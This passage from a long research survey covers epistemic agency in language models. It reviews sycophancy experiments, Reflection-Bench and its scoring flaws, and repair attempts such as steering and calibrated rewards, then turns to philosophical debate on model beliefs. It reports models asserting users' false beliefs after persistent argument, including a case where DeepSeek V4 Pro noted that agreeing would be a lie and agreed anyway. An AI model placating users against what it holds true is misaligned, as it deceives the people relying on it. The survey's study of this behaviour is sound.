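Users who object often suggest another answer. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, used short-answer questions to separate the effect of the suggestion from that of the objection. Qwen2.5-7B repeated 81 wrong answers when Tran asked it to answer again. Asking several more times fixed two and starting a new chat fixed none, but stating the correct answer fixed 75–95%, depending on the wording. Stating a plausible wrong answer also made models abandon many right ones. A bare objection made models change right answers but rarely correct wrong ones, probably because these models had to reply briefly. Adopting a user's suggestion can be reasonable, since users often know things that a model doesn't, but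 a model that adopts true and false suggestions alike will be only as accurate as its user.

Larger and more recent models also give in if the user keeps arguing. In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) had a language model play a mistaken user who never conceded and made a new argument in each of up to 25 turns. Half of the conversations concerned a factual error and half a stereotype. The table shows the percentage of conversations in which the model had collapsed, meaning that it had asserted the user's false belief as a general truth.

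| Model | Factual error, 5 turns | Factual error, 25 turns | Stereotype, 5 turns | Stereotype, 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51 | 97 | 41 | 62 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50 | 92 | 30 | 55 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42 | 74 | 9 | 21 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25 | 65 | 0 | 20 |

The factual columns include the 2–8% of questions on which a model did not state the correct position at the start. The simulated user argued for 25 turns, which few real users would do, and used fallacious arguments as well as plain insistence. Models weakened their position after 44.3% of emotional appeals and 21.6% of plain objections. But the simulated user chose its tactics as the conversation developed, so emotion itself may not explain the difference. Claude Sonnet 5 judged the replies, including its own. A human annotator agreed with it on 88 of 100 turns.

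When the models' reasoning was available, it often still contained the correct fact at the moment of collapse. It did in 83% of the factual collapses for Gemini and DeepSeek, and in half of those for Claude Sonnet 5. In one conversation, DeepSeek V4 Pro eventually agreed that traffic lights detect cars by weight. It had written in its reasoning that agreeing would be a lie, and had planned a correction that it then left out of its reply. If the written reasoning is a guide to what the model believed, it still believed the claim was false when it agreed with the user.

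### Could one fault explain both failures?

Perhaps models weigh evidence by how official, explicit or emphatic it is, rather than by how strongly it favors one hypothesis over another, which the Bayes factor measures. If so, they would overreact to a professional panel or a firmly stated answer and underreact to an inconspicuous number in a tool's output. For example, the difference between three hydrogen atoms and six was strong evidence against the isopropyl ester, but it was only one figure in a long record.

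Several results fit this explanation. False panels led models to answer as often as true panels did, and the models Igoe and colleagues tested gave too much weight to genome-wide summaries. Tran also gave models a retrieved sentence as evidence. Sentences that lacked the correct answer corrected few errors, but in the worst case they made a model abandon 70% of its right answers.

Other results don't fit this explanation. Models answered less often when given a panel for the wrong asset than when given no data. That panel has the same form as one for the right asset, so the models do check at least one aspect of relevance. In some collapses, the correct fact remained in the reasoning, which suggests that the models were placating users rather than misjudging the evidence. Earlier research summarised by Tran traces this tendency partly to training on human judgements that reward agreement.

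*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that found two failures together in older models: Gemma 3, GPT-4o and o1-preview. The models became more confident in an answer once they had chosen it and were reluctant to change it, but they also gave far more weight to advice that contradicted them than to advice that agreed. These biases depend on who gave the answer and whether the advice agrees with it, not on how impressive the evidence looks.

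A preference for form therefore probably explains some of the overreaction, but is unlikely to fully explain both failures. To test this directly, researchers could present the same fact as a bare number and as a polished report, separately vary how strongly it bears on the question, and measure how much a model's confidence changes. If form were the whole explanation, the polished version would have the larger effect at every strength, and a strong result presented plainly would have little effect.

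### Attempts at repair

Making a model less likely to change its answers is a poor remedy if it also makes the model less likely to correct its mistakes. Lee steered Qwen3-4B's internal activity towards keeping its answers, in a version of the test that did not allow reasoning. Steering stopped the model from abandoning right answers, which it had previously done 6.1% of the time, but also reduced the share of wrong answers it corrected from 13.8% to 1.5%.

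A more specific instruction worked better in Aggarwal's experiment. Instructing models to decide first whether anyone could know the answer reduced the share of questions they answered with a full panel from 54.0% to 10.2%. An equally long instruction to be thorough and diligent reduced it only to 47.6%.

Aggarwal also trained a small model on 540 simple cases, mostly about dice, coins, jars and timers. The trained model declined or tried to search on all 40 of the original share-price questions, and still answered questions that the data could settle. This behavior depended on the format of the prompt. When the format left no room for reasoning, the model often ran a useless search instead of declining. One version, trained on slightly fewer cases, gave a probability for all 48 unpredictable questions about cryptocurrency and the weather.

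Another approach is to make the agent keep an explicit record of its beliefs. Takahara and Mizoguchi (2026), in *Toward Auditable AI Scientists*, built a harness that stores each hypothesis with a probability and the evidence for and against it. The agent can change the probability only by attaching evidence that passes a check. It can mark a hypothesis as supported only at 0.8 or above, and as refuted only at 0.2 or below. In one task, an agent running GPT-5.5 had to explain how atoms arrange themselves in a fixed simulation of a family of crystals. It gave a plausible textbook mechanism a probability of 0.50, tested it, lowered the probability to 0.14 and rejected it.

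With an ordinary planning harness, the same model spent 83% of its classified steps on tests and none on updating beliefs. The comparison used only three runs per harness and counted only explicit updates, which the new harness is designed to elicit. It therefore shows that a harness can make an agent record changes of belief, but not that the resulting beliefs are more accurate. No hypothesis that began with a probability above 0.7 was overturned. Takahara and Mizoguchi suggest that the agent may have been right about these hypotheses, or may not have tested them severely enough.

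Training can improve the size of a model's updates. Igoe and colleagues trained an open model with the reward 1 − (*p* − θ)², where *p* is the probability it states and θ is 1 if the hypothesis is true and 0 if it is false. A model that gives a hypothesis a 70% chance of being true gets the highest average reward by stating 0.7, so the reward favours honest probabilities. The trained model's updates were closer to the right size than those of Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and it stopped overweighting genome-wide summaries. A version trained on two of the three fields of biology and tested on the third remained well calibrated but lost much of its ability to tell true hypotheses from false ones, which suggests that judging what a result bears on requires knowledge of the field.

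That training needs hypotheses whose truth is already known. *EpiAgent* (2026) avoids this by having a model play games against itself. At each turn, the model guesses the other player's private information, such as their card in a simple form of poker, then chooses a move. The reward for the guess depends on how well it predicts what the model observes next, so training doesn't require access to the hidden card. EpiAgent outperformed agents that relied on prompting and an agent trained without the separate guessing stage. Its guesses became more accurate during training, and altering them showed that they contributed to its choice of moves.

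So far the method covers only fixed facts about other players in poker and a bargaining game, where the next move tests each guess. The bakery's agent might similarly learn its drivers' limits from how they respond to its plans. A scientific agent may have to wait much longer for a result. If it also chose its own experiments, it could earn the reward by running ones with easily predicted results.

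## Reflection-Bench and the measurement of epistemic agency as a whole

The experiments described so far each measure one part of epistemic agency, such as asking questions or checking finished work. Li and colleagues designed Reflection-Bench, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in July 2025, to measure the whole capacity. They divided their cycle of prediction and revision into seven parts and chose a psychological test for each:

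- **Prediction.** In the weather prediction task, the model sees today's weather and the state of two sensors, then predicts whether tomorrow will be sunny or rainy. One sensor state means that the weather will probably stay the same, and the other that it will probably change.
- **Decision-making.** In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, the model matches a card such as "triangle green 4" to one of four others. It learns only whether each match was right, and has to work out whether the rule is shape, colour or number. The rule changes every 12 trials without warning.
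- **Perception.** In the oddball test, the model comments on eight sentences, one of which doesn't belong, such as a remark about bananas in a passage on the Great Wall of China. The prompt doesn't ask it to look for anything odd.
- **Memory.** In the n-back test, the model sees letters one at a time and says whether each matches the letter two steps earlier.
- **Counterfactual thinking.** In a version of the Iowa gambling task, the model draws from four decks. Two pay $100 a card but lose $25 or $30 on average once their penalties are included. The other two pay $50 and gain $25 or $30 on average. After seeing the result of its choice, the model may keep it or choose again.
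- **Belief updating.** In the probabilistic reversal task, one of two options pays 80% of the time and the other 20%. Halfway through, the odds swap without notice.
- **Meta-reflection.** In the meta-bandit, one of two options always pays and the other never does, and they swap every two trials. ("Bandit" is a traditional name for a slot machine.)

For weather prediction, the researchers work out what probabilities a model's predictions imply and compare them with the true ones:

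score = 100 × (1 − average error / largest possible average error)

Suppose the weather stays the same 90% of the time under one sensor state and 10% under the other, and a model ignores the sensors and always predicts no change. Its predictions imply a 100% probability of no change in both states, so its errors are 0.1 and 0.9. The average error is 0.5 and the largest possible is 0.9, which gives a score of 44.

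### Why reacting is not enough in the meta-bandit

A simple strategy for choosing between two options is to stay after a win and switch after a loss. It works reasonably well when the odds change rarely, but in the meta-bandit it fails at every swap:

| Trial | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side that pays | left | left | right | right | left | left | right | right |
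| Reactive agent chooses | left | left | left | right | right | left | left | right |
| Reward | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The agent learns which side is rewarded just before the reward switches to the other side. Over 40 trials it collects at most 21 rewards, while choosing by coin toss would yield 20 on average. An agent that recognised the pattern after six trials could change sides before each switch and collect 38.

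Success in this task would be weak evidence of meta-reflection, because a short program that counts to two would also succeed. Failure is more informative, since the pattern is simple and repeats often.

### Results for an earlier generation of models

Li and colleagues tested 16 models, including o1-preview, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with up to three prompt styles. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest average, 68.78 out of 100, when prompted to think step by step. The smallest model, Qwen2.5-7B, had the lowest, 40.37. These averages leave out the meta-bandit, in which no model found the pattern. Most of the models followed the reactive strategy.

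To estimate how well a model could score by chance, Reflection-Bench simulated a million random players on each of five tasks and set a threshold that only 5% of them exceeded. No model passed all five thresholds, but o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o each passed four with at least one prompt.

In card sorting, the models often went back to matching by shape. Their average accuracy was 80% while shape was the first rule, 44% when the rule changed to colour, and 26% when it changed to number. When the rule returned to shape, accuracy rose to 76%. A player that always sorted by shape would be right about a quarter of the time under another rule if the features varied independently, so the models had hardly adapted to number. Li and colleagues call this tendency to return to shape the "shape sink". But shape was both the first rule and the first word in every card's description, so the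 test can't show whether the models kept using the rule they had learned first or favoured the first feature listed. The number rule may also have been unfair, because the four cards in the published prompt show one, two, one and four shapes. Unless this is a misprint, a card with three shapes had no match.

These results are now history. The benchmark's project page lists no results for later models, and nobody else appears to have published any, so the present level on Reflection-Bench is unknown. Results from similar tests suggest that it would be higher:

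- Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, gave ten models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, a different version of card sorting. With cards described in text, the best models matched or exceeded the range of 11 human participants.
- Bugaud (2026), in *CheeseBench*, adapted nine experiments on rats and mice, such as mazes and levers, in which models had to discover the goal from rewards. Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded in 86.7% of trials, above a reference rate of 78.9% derived from published studies of the animals.

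Neither result can be converted into a Reflection-Bench score. The meta-bandit in particular might now be easy for a reasoning model that reviews its past results before choosing, but that is a guess.

### Problems with the scores

The reversal task uses the same formula as weather prediction, which treats the share of a model's last five choices that went to each side as its belief about the odds. This can penalise a model for choosing well. If the left side is rewarded 80% of the time, choosing left every time brings the most reward, but the formula treats this as a belief that left is rewarded 100% of the time and gives an error of 0.2.

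Over 40 trials, a player that switches sides after every loss would choose the better side about 80% of the time. This happens to equal the true odds, so the player would score about 79. A second player that knows the better side from the start, stays with it, and switches three trials after the reversal would score only about 68, although it would earn more, about 0.75 rewards per trial compared with 0.67. The threshold for luck on this task is 67.87, so the score can hardly distinguish the second player from a lucky random one.

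This weakens the finding that no model beat chance on all five tasks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet cleared the other four thresholds and missed this one by 1.5 points when it answered freely. (Low scores can still reflect a real failure. The models that scored below 50 kept choosing the side that had stopped paying.)

The published threshold for card sorting, 66.67%, also looks wrong. A player choosing among four cards at random would be right about 25% of the time, and would get more than a third right in fewer than one run in twenty. With a threshold of about a third, nearly every model would pass this test. Even then, no model would pass all five tests, because the only two that beat chance at weather prediction both failed the reversal task.

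The prompt affected scores too. DeepSeek-V3 got 64% on the memory test when it had to answer directly and 100% when told to think step by step. Li and colleagues set out to measure the capacity of the base model, but a score from one prompt can't separate that capacity from the prompt's effect. In Bugaud's experiments, one small model's success rate ranged from 20% to 57% depending on settings such as how many past steps it saw and how many actions it chose at once. Bugaud concludes that the results describe the agent and its interface together.

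### Does it measure epistemic agency?

One strength of Reflection-Bench is that researchers can change the settings of most of its tests, so a model that has seen a test before can't just recall the answers. Li and colleagues checked this by testing Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 70B trained on data from human psychology experiments. Centaur averaged 46.3 on five tasks, compared with 55.2 for the original model, so familiarity with such experiments gave it no advantage. However, Centaur learned from people's choices, including their mistakes, and might have imitated them rather than tried to score well. A model can also still recognise a famous test when its settings change. If it recognises card sorting, for example, it can expect the rule to change, whatever the number of trials.

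The second strength is breadth. The tests cover what a model expects, does and notices, and how it revises its expectations. In most of them, the model has to learn something that isn't in any training text, such as the current rule.

The main weakness of Reflection-Bench is that the model never decides whether to inquire. The prompt always asks for the next prediction, match or choice, and the model gets information as a by-product of answering. Two of the tests reward a little exploration, because trying an unfamiliar deck or card can teach the model something. The meta-bandit doesn't require even that, since a result on one side also reveals what the other would have given. No test lets the model ask a question, run a check or put off its answer, so an agent could get full marks on all seven without ever thinking to ask for information it needs.

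*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) let models including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 choose their own goals in a learning task, and found that they chose differently from people doing the same task.

Another weakness is that a test may measure one ability in people and a different one in models. The n-back test is difficult for people because they have to hold the letters in memory. A model has every earlier letter in its context, so it only has to count back two places. Haznitrama and colleagues found a similar contrast in a game of searching boxes for hidden tokens. People scored 0.90 from memory and 0.98 when they could see their past moves. Several models scored close to zero on a difficult version with pictures, although they could always see their past moves. Only two of the ten models had difficulty with the same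 conditions as people. The comparison is small, with 11 participants, but it is a reason not to assume that a test measures the same ability in both.

The oddball test scores what a model writes, which may not show everything it notices. The prompt asks for short comments, so a model might recognise that the sentence about bananas is out of place but simply comment on potassium, or leave the sentence out. o1-preview had the second-highest average of any model but scored only 25 to 27 on this test, which might reflect poor perception or just a different way of replying.

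General ability could also explain much of the ranking. Reflection-Bench scores largely rise with model size and strength. Haznitrama and colleagues found a correlation of 0.86 between their psychological tests and 11 ordinary benchmarks across ten models. Epistemic agency might well improve with general ability, but a measure of it should also identify capable models that inquire badly.

### What an average conceals

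Models with similar averages can have very different strengths. In Reflection-Bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's best average was 68.78 and o1-preview's was 66.57. With the prompts that gave those averages, Claude scored 85 on weather prediction and 58 on reversal, while o1-preview scored 60 and 74 on the same tasks. Someone choosing a model for a setting that changes without warning would need the score for each task.

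Even a score for one ability can combine different behaviours. *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) turns card sorting into a test of tool use. Agents have three groups of interchangeable scheduling tools. Only one group works at a time, and the working group changes without notice. The main score is the product of the shares of calls that go to the working group after each change. An agent that always calls the working group and one other has a share of one half, so after two changes it scores 0.25, even though it completes every task.

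GPT-5.5 behaved much like this. When the group that worked changed and then changed back, GPT-5.5 scored 0.27 but completed nearly every task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored higher, 0.41, but completed only 75% of tasks, because in some runs it settled on a group that had stopped working. If extra calls do little harm, GPT-5.5's approach is better.

Ye then told the agents to reuse the tool that had last worked and to switch groups after a failure. GPT-5.5's average rose from 0.14 to 0.86 and DeepSeek's from 0.38 to 0.74, but two weaker models barely improved. A low score can therefore come from a habit that one instruction changes or from a difficulty that it doesn't remove.

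### What a fuller measure would need

A test of epistemic agency as a whole would have to meet four requirements, which follow from these weaknesses and from the experiments in earlier sections.

The test must leave the agent to decide whether to inquire. The agent must be able to finish without looking for more information, and the prompt must not suggest that anything is missing. Otherwise the test measures how well the agent inquires when told to. Some tasks should have no missing information, so that an agent that always asks gains no advantage.

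A test needs a known value for each piece of information. Without one, it can count questions but can't distinguish useful ones from useless ones. The value should account for every answer an agent could reasonably expect, not only the true one.

A test of how a model responds to altered evidence needs edits that change what the evidence supports and, for comparison, harmless edits, as in Zhang and Li's experiment. *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026) used both kinds. Its trained agent correctly kept its answer after 92% of paraphrases, but responded correctly to only 69% of edits that changed the meaning. In one example, the researchers deleted the passage that gave the birthplace of a museum's founder, and the agent reported that the text named the founder but not the birthplace.

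Separate scores for noticing gaps in information, choosing questions and using the answers show where an agent needs to improve. Suppose one agent notices 50% of the gaps, asks the right question about 60% of those, and uses 90% of the answers, while another has rates of 90%, 60% and 50%. Both handle 27% of the gaps successfully, but the first needs help recognising what is missing and the second needs help using what it learns.

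The table compares existing tests with these requirements. The last column lists the abilities that each test scores separately.

| Test | Unprompted inquiry | Known value | Altered evidence | Separate scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection-Bench (Li and colleagues) | No | No | Yes | Seven mental functions |
| Changing tools (Ye) | Partly, agents choose their tools | No | Yes | Choosing tools, completing tasks |
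| Ask2Decide (Tang and colleagues) | No, agents know to ask first | Yes | Partly, plans with and without the facts | Choosing questions, planning, recovering |
| Evidence-grounded accuracy (Zhang and Li) | Partly, agents choose their analysis | Partly, one statistic decides each question | Yes | Noticing, using |
| SeekBench (*Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?*) | Partly, agents decide when to stop | No | No | Grounding, recovery, calibration |
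| Self-verification (Luo and colleagues) | Yes, for checks | No | No | Starting a check, detecting errors, repairing them |

None of these tests both lets the agent choose, unprompted, whether to inquire and uses information whose value is known. Ask2Decide comes closest to a complete test of asking, but its agents are told to ask before they plan.

A combined test could use the bakery. The evaluator would give an agent the same delivery request in four versions, without mentioning questions:

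1. The records include the driver's 10:00 limit.
2. Only the driver knows about the limit.
3. Only the driver knows about it, but the routes end so early that no plausible limit would change the plan.
4. Only the driver knows about it, and his answer is 9:00 instead of 10:00.

A good agent would ask only in the second and fourth versions, and its plans in those two would differ whenever the earlier limit required it. The evaluator could score noticing by whether the agent identifies the return time as unknown, choosing by whether it asks the driver, and using by whether its plan fits the answer.

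This design works because a program can calculate the best plan for every possible answer. For an open scientific question, nobody can calculate each experiment's value in advance. A test with exact values would therefore cover routes, rosters and similar problems much better than research, where most of the work is deciding what to find out.

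## Whether a language model can be an epistemic agent at all

Even if an agent passed the bakery test, asking the driver when he had to be back only if the answer could change the plan, some philosophers and scientists would deny that it was an epistemic agent. They argue either that a language model has no beliefs to direct or that nobody can hold it to the beliefs it has. A test score can't settle the disagreement, because they dispute what the behaviour amounts to, not whether it occurs. Philosophers had a similar dispute about people long before language models existed, which matters here because a condition that people fail can't distinguish them from machines.

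### Do people control what they believe?

In 1988, William Alston argued against the view that a belief is justified if the believer has met an obligation in holding it. Obligation requires voluntary control, and Alston thought that people have too little of it over their beliefs. *Doxastic Voluntarism, Pt. 2* (2011), a set of Harvard course notes, lists three kinds of control that he considered:

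- People have basic control over what they can simply do, such as raising an arm. Nobody can believe something obviously false in this way.
- They have immediate control over what they can bring about right away by doing something else, such as opening a door. Looking for more evidence might seem to give them this control over belief, but it makes no difference to most of what they see or remember. When it does, they rarely look with the intention of reaching one particular belief.
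- They have long-range control over what they can bring about with repeated effort, such as losing weight. Someone could avoid contrary evidence and keep company with believers for years, but this rarely produces the intended belief.

One objection to Alston's principle that people can have obligations only where they have voluntary control is that it seems to prove too much. Similar reasoning suggests that people can have reasons only where they have voluntary control, and then nobody would have reasons to believe anything. Feldman and Conee's *Evidentialism* (1985) rejects the link between control and justification. Someone who sees that the lights are on can't help believing it, yet the belief is clearly justified. This answers Alston on justification, but it doesn't show that believing involves agency.

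In *Controlling Attitudes*, Hieronymi (2004) agrees that nobody can believe at will, but argues that people control their beliefs in two other ways. On her account, believing something means taking it to be true in a way that makes one answerable to certain questions, such as what shows it to be true. Someone who only imagines it doesn't have to answer those questions. Suppose a woman is a terrible liar, and her life depends on testifying convincingly that the butler is innocent. She has an excellent reason to want to believe he is innocent, but that reason bears only on whether the belief would be useful, so finding it convincing doesn't make her believe it.

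People exercise what Hieronymi calls evaluative control over their beliefs when they settle what is true. Someone who expects a 45-minute drive to the airport, and then learns that she must leave at rush hour, reconsiders the question and so changes her belief. People exercise managerial control when they take some action to affect a belief, much as they would to move a coffee cup. For example, someone kept awake by worry about friends driving home in a storm can phone them. The wish to sleep is a reason to phone, but only what the friends say is a reason to believe that they are safe.

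The phone call, like the bakery agent's message to the driver, is an ordinary action. Alston's argument therefore counts only against the part of epistemic agency that consists of accepting and revising beliefs. Hieronymi also argues that people cannot intend at will, just as they cannot believe at will. If this inability made belief passive, it would make intention passive too, which few people would accept.

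Kearl (2023), in *Epistemic control without voluntarism*, explains control over a belief by how the belief is caused. Tia draws 99 black balls from an urn of 100 and becomes confident that the last one is black. Ham draws the same 99 balls, but becomes confident only because a hammer hits his head. Tia's confidence comes from her belief that the last ball will be black if the others were, while Ham's does not. Kearl thinks Tia shows epistemic agency even though she never chose what to believe.

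Other philosophers think that this is too little to count as epistemic agency. In *Epistemic agency*, Setiya (2013) accepts that people believe things for reasons, but denies that they are active in belief, inference or judgement in any further sense. According to *Husserl on Epistemic Agency*, part of Setiya's argument is that belief is a static state, whereas acting is dynamic. Simion replies that sitting in a chair and holding a glass are also states, yet they involve a person's agency in a way that being tall does not.

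Hilary Kornblith, in the 2012 book *On Reflection*, calls epistemic agency "nothing more than a bit of mythology", a phrase that Kearl quotes. Kornblith argues that people do not take charge of their beliefs by reflecting on them, because reflection is one more mental process, which may or may not be reliable. A biased person can reflect on a biased judgement and approve it.

Catherine Elgin and Ernest Sosa defended epistemic agency in 2013. Elgin compares epistemic agents to legislators who make the rules that bind them. Sosa locates agency in judgement, where a thinker tries to answer a question correctly but can also withhold judgement, as the huntress in his example can hold her fire. Elgin's standard would be much harder for a language model to meet than Kearl's. But if Kornblith is right that people have no special reflective power, lacking one would not distinguish a model from people.

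### Does a model only continue text?

*Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc, makes the most direct case against language models. The argument has four steps:

1. A model assigns a probability to every possible next token, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats.
2. This process is a random walk on a graph, in which the points are tokens and the links are learned probabilities.
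3. Nothing in the walk represents truth or evidence. True and false continuations come from the same distribution, with no internal difference between them.
4. A model therefore forms no beliefs, and its conclusion is only the place where the walk ends.

On this view, a larger model just estimates the probabilities better, and adding search tools makes a system "more convincing rather than more knowing".

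The first step is correct, but the third doesn't follow from the second. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) uses the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference that a model can only predict tokens because its initial training rewarded predicting tokens. Models also go through later training for other purposes, and the goal that shaped a system doesn't fully describe what the system does. For example, selection for reproductive success shaped the human brain, but the brain can do more than reproduce.

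The graph also doesn't explain how the model arrives at its probabilities, which depend on the whole preceding text, not just the last token. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^5000 possible texts of 1,000 tokens. Almost none of them appeared in training, so the model can't look up a stored probability for each and has to calculate it. The walk describes only the results, not whether the model gets them by, for example, keeping track of which driver has to be back at what time. Deleting the 10:00 limit from the bakery's records changes the context, which can change the probability that the model asks about the limit. A model could therefore ask only when it needs to and still fit the description of a walk on the graph.

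Experiments can test the claim that nothing inside a model represents the world. According to Millière and Buckner, philosophers commonly require that a representation carry information about something and that the system use that information. A model called Othello-GPT appears to meet both conditions. Researchers trained it only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without the rules or a picture of the board. They then trained classifiers to read the state of all 64 squares from the model's internal activity, with an error rate of 1.7%. When they changed the internal state for one square, the model's next move changed to one that was legal on the altered board. However, later work suggests that the model relies on many local rules, some of them conflicting, rather than one consistent picture of the board. Othello is also much simpler than a real setting such as a bakery.

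The evidence about truth is more mixed. Kumaran and colleagues changed how often Gemma abstained by steering its confidence, and models' confidence is at least somewhat higher for right answers than for wrong ones, so it is too strong to claim that there is no internal difference between true and false answers. But Millière and Buckner describe work by Levinstein and Herrmann on classifiers trained to detect truth in a model's internal activity. The classifiers did worse than chance on negations of the statements they had learned from, probably because they had learned to detect something that often accompanies truth in simple sentences. Researchers have yet to show that models have a general internal marker of truth.

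*Epistemological Fault Lines* is more persuasive about contact with the world. The world, other people and institutions expose a person's mistakes, whereas a model alone receives only its input. An agent's tools expose some of its mistakes. When GLM-5.2 wrote a faulty proof, the compiler rejected it, and the model found and repaired the mistake. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc treat tools as additions to the model that don't change what it is. Even if they are right, their conclusion would apply only to the model by itself, and the whole agent asks, searches and checks.

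### Could a model have beliefs?

A system can represent the world without believing anything about it. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues point out in *Are Language Models Rational?* (2024) that tracks in the snow carry information about the local wildlife, although the snow doesn't know anything. People also have representations that are not beliefs. Beliefs have to meet the standard of truth, so it is a mistake to believe falsely that you are the head chef of a French restaurant, but not to imagine it.

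Hofweber and colleagues think that a model trained only to predict text may have no beliefs, even if it represents the world. Its internal states only have to help with prediction, so a false but simpler picture of the world would serve that purpose if it predicted the text better. But after this first stage, developers usually train models further, often by having people rate their responses. If the ratings reward truthfulness, representing the world accurately can become part of the internal states' function, and those states can become beliefs.

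The same reasoning creates a problem for this reply. Raters reward what seems true to them, so a state that produced convincing falsehoods would also be serving its function. This is a practical concern because models tend to agree with mistaken users, a tendency that earlier research traces partly to such ratings. Training against known outcomes fits the account better. Igoe and colleagues, for example, rewarded a model according to whether each hypothesis was in fact true. Whether a given model has beliefs would then depend on details of its training that companies rarely publish.

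Hofweber and colleagues also distinguish being irrational from being arational. A person with contradictory beliefs is irrational because they violate a norm that applies to them, whereas a toaster is arational because no such norm applies to it. They argue that norms of coherence apply to some language models and not to others. One of the agents studied by Ríos-García and colleagues ruled out an isopropyl ester and then submitted it as its answer. That agent was irrational if the norms apply to it and merely malfunctioned if they don't. Counting such contradictions in an experiment can't determine which is the case.

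Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, approach belief through the role it plays. Nearly every theory explains belief by some combination of internal representations and dispositions to act. They argue that language models meet five common conditions for representation:

- Their internal states carry information about the world.
- Those states affect what the models produce.
- They support familiar patterns of reasoning.
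- Their structure mirrors the structure of what they represent.
- They arise through a process of selection, in this case training.

Goldstein and Levinstein leave open whether models also have the dispositions. They think this depends mainly on whether a model's outputs are stable enough to be best explained by the model pursuing goals. They find models' behaviour in games suggestive but not decisive.

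The experiments on changing beliefs provide evidence on both sides. If a model abandons a right answer because someone asks "Are you sure?", it is hard to attribute a firm belief to it. But when DeepSeek V4 Pro agreed that traffic lights detect cars by weight, it had just written in its reasoning that agreeing would be a lie. The idea that the model had a belief but aimed to placate the user explains this better than the idea that it had no belief, so a model's assertions can be less stable than its beliefs.

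Cappelen and Dever, as summarised by Millière and Buckner, think much less evidence is enough. They argue that people constantly and reliably describe chatbots as answering questions, and that answering a question presupposes beliefs and intentions. But people also talk of finding an answer in a dictionary, so ordinary language seems a weak guide here.

Herrmann and Levinstein set a stricter standard for attributing beliefs to a model. The model's internal states must track the truth, be consistent with one another, be readable by the same method across topics, and guide what the model does. They argue that current methods of measuring belief do not meet this standard. The sense of belief used here is much less demanding, so a model can have beliefs in this sense but not in a stricter one.

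### Answering for a commitment

Leighton (2025), in *Do LLMs Speak?*, distinguishes norm-sensitivity, the capacity to track linguistic norms and adapt to them, from norm-responsibility, the capacity to own commitments and be accountable for them. Models acquire norm-sensitivity through statistical learning, but in Leighton's view they entirely lack norm-responsibility. If belief involves answerability, as Hieronymi thinks, this is an objection to the claim that models have beliefs as well as to the claim that they speak.

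However, answerability has two parts. When asked for reasons, an answerable person can give them or withdraw the claim. Others can also rightly blame that person or hold them to their word.

Models can do the first to some extent. If the manager tells the bakery's agent that the driver's limit is now 9:00, the agent can withdraw the plan and explain why. Keeping a commitment over time is harder. If the agent promises to check with the driver at six, it will check only if the harness stores the promise and starts the model again. Leighton analyzes only the model's architecture, which isn't enough to determine what such an agent can do.

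If the driver is late, the manager can complain to the agent, but the agent can't compensate anyone, and it is unclear whether anything she could do would matter to it. She will probably blame the company that sold the agent, or herself for relying on it. Better planning wouldn't change this, because blame depends on what people can reasonably demand and from whom.

Simion argues that believing is an exercise of agency, because people are responsible for their beliefs and could not be if it weren't. As evidence that they are responsible, she points out that people constantly criticise one another's beliefs, and defend their own rather than dismiss the criticism as inappropriate. This argument doesn't yet carry over to language models, since people mostly criticise a model's answers as they would criticise a product.

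But her criterion might apply to a model. She holds that exercising epistemic agency requires only an unobstructed capacity to respond to evidence, a criterion that doesn't involve blame. The tradition she builds on also allows for degrees. People blame three-year-olds less than adults for false statements, because their capacity to respond to reasons is less robust. A system could similarly have some epistemic agency and little or no responsibility.

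### Reflection and resistance to revision

*Epistemic Agency in the Age of Large Language Models* (2026), an article from the University of Toronto, argues that language model outputs are not knowledge because they lack reflective regulation, resistance to revision and normative commitment. It accepts that models are good at recognising patterns and developing hypotheses, but regards reflective control as distinctly human. It therefore proposes AI systems that support people's inquiry without claiming authority of their own.

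Normative commitment raises the same questions as Leighton's argument. The other two claims can largely be tested by experiment, but the results don't support a general verdict. When a simulated user kept arguing for a false belief, models often gave in, but how much they resisted varied by model and topic, so models don't simply lack resistance. Resistance can also be a fault, as it was in the agents that kept answering PECAM1 after the researchers had reversed the data.

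Reflective regulation is also a matter of degree. Models often use their confidence to decide whether to answer when the prompt offers the choice, but they seem less likely to seek more evidence on their own. Kornblith's argument suggests that even frequent reflection would prove little unless it was reliable. The small medical models that Jin and colleagues tested reflected on their answers, in a sense, but accepted most of the wrong ones.

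People may have one advantage over language models. *A Case for Epistemic Agency* points out that people can refine their own dispositions to form beliefs, which indirectly affects their later beliefs. Someone who learns that she trusts confident speakers too readily can train herself out of it. A model's parameters normally stay fixed while people use it, so reflection doesn't change its dispositions. A model running as an agent can save a note for its next run, but the note changes only what the model reads. This limitation comes from how developers deploy most models, and a system that kept learning from its own experience might not have it.

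### What experiments can and cannot test

Marchal and colleagues try to avoid most of these disputes by defining an epistemic AI agent by what it does. They suggest that an AI system can produce justified outputs without understanding or intending truth, as long as it reliably tracks the truth. Reliable tracking can't be sufficient for agency, because a thermometer reliably tracks temperature and is Simion's example of something that is clearly not an epistemic agent. Marchal and colleagues' definition excludes the thermometer by also requiring the autonomous pursuit of epistemic goals. But they describe agents in general as pursuing goals in light of their beliefs about the environment, so they still need some notion of belief, if only a functional one.

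Each argument against models combines claims that experiments can test with claims about what the results would mean.

| Argument | What experiments can test | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
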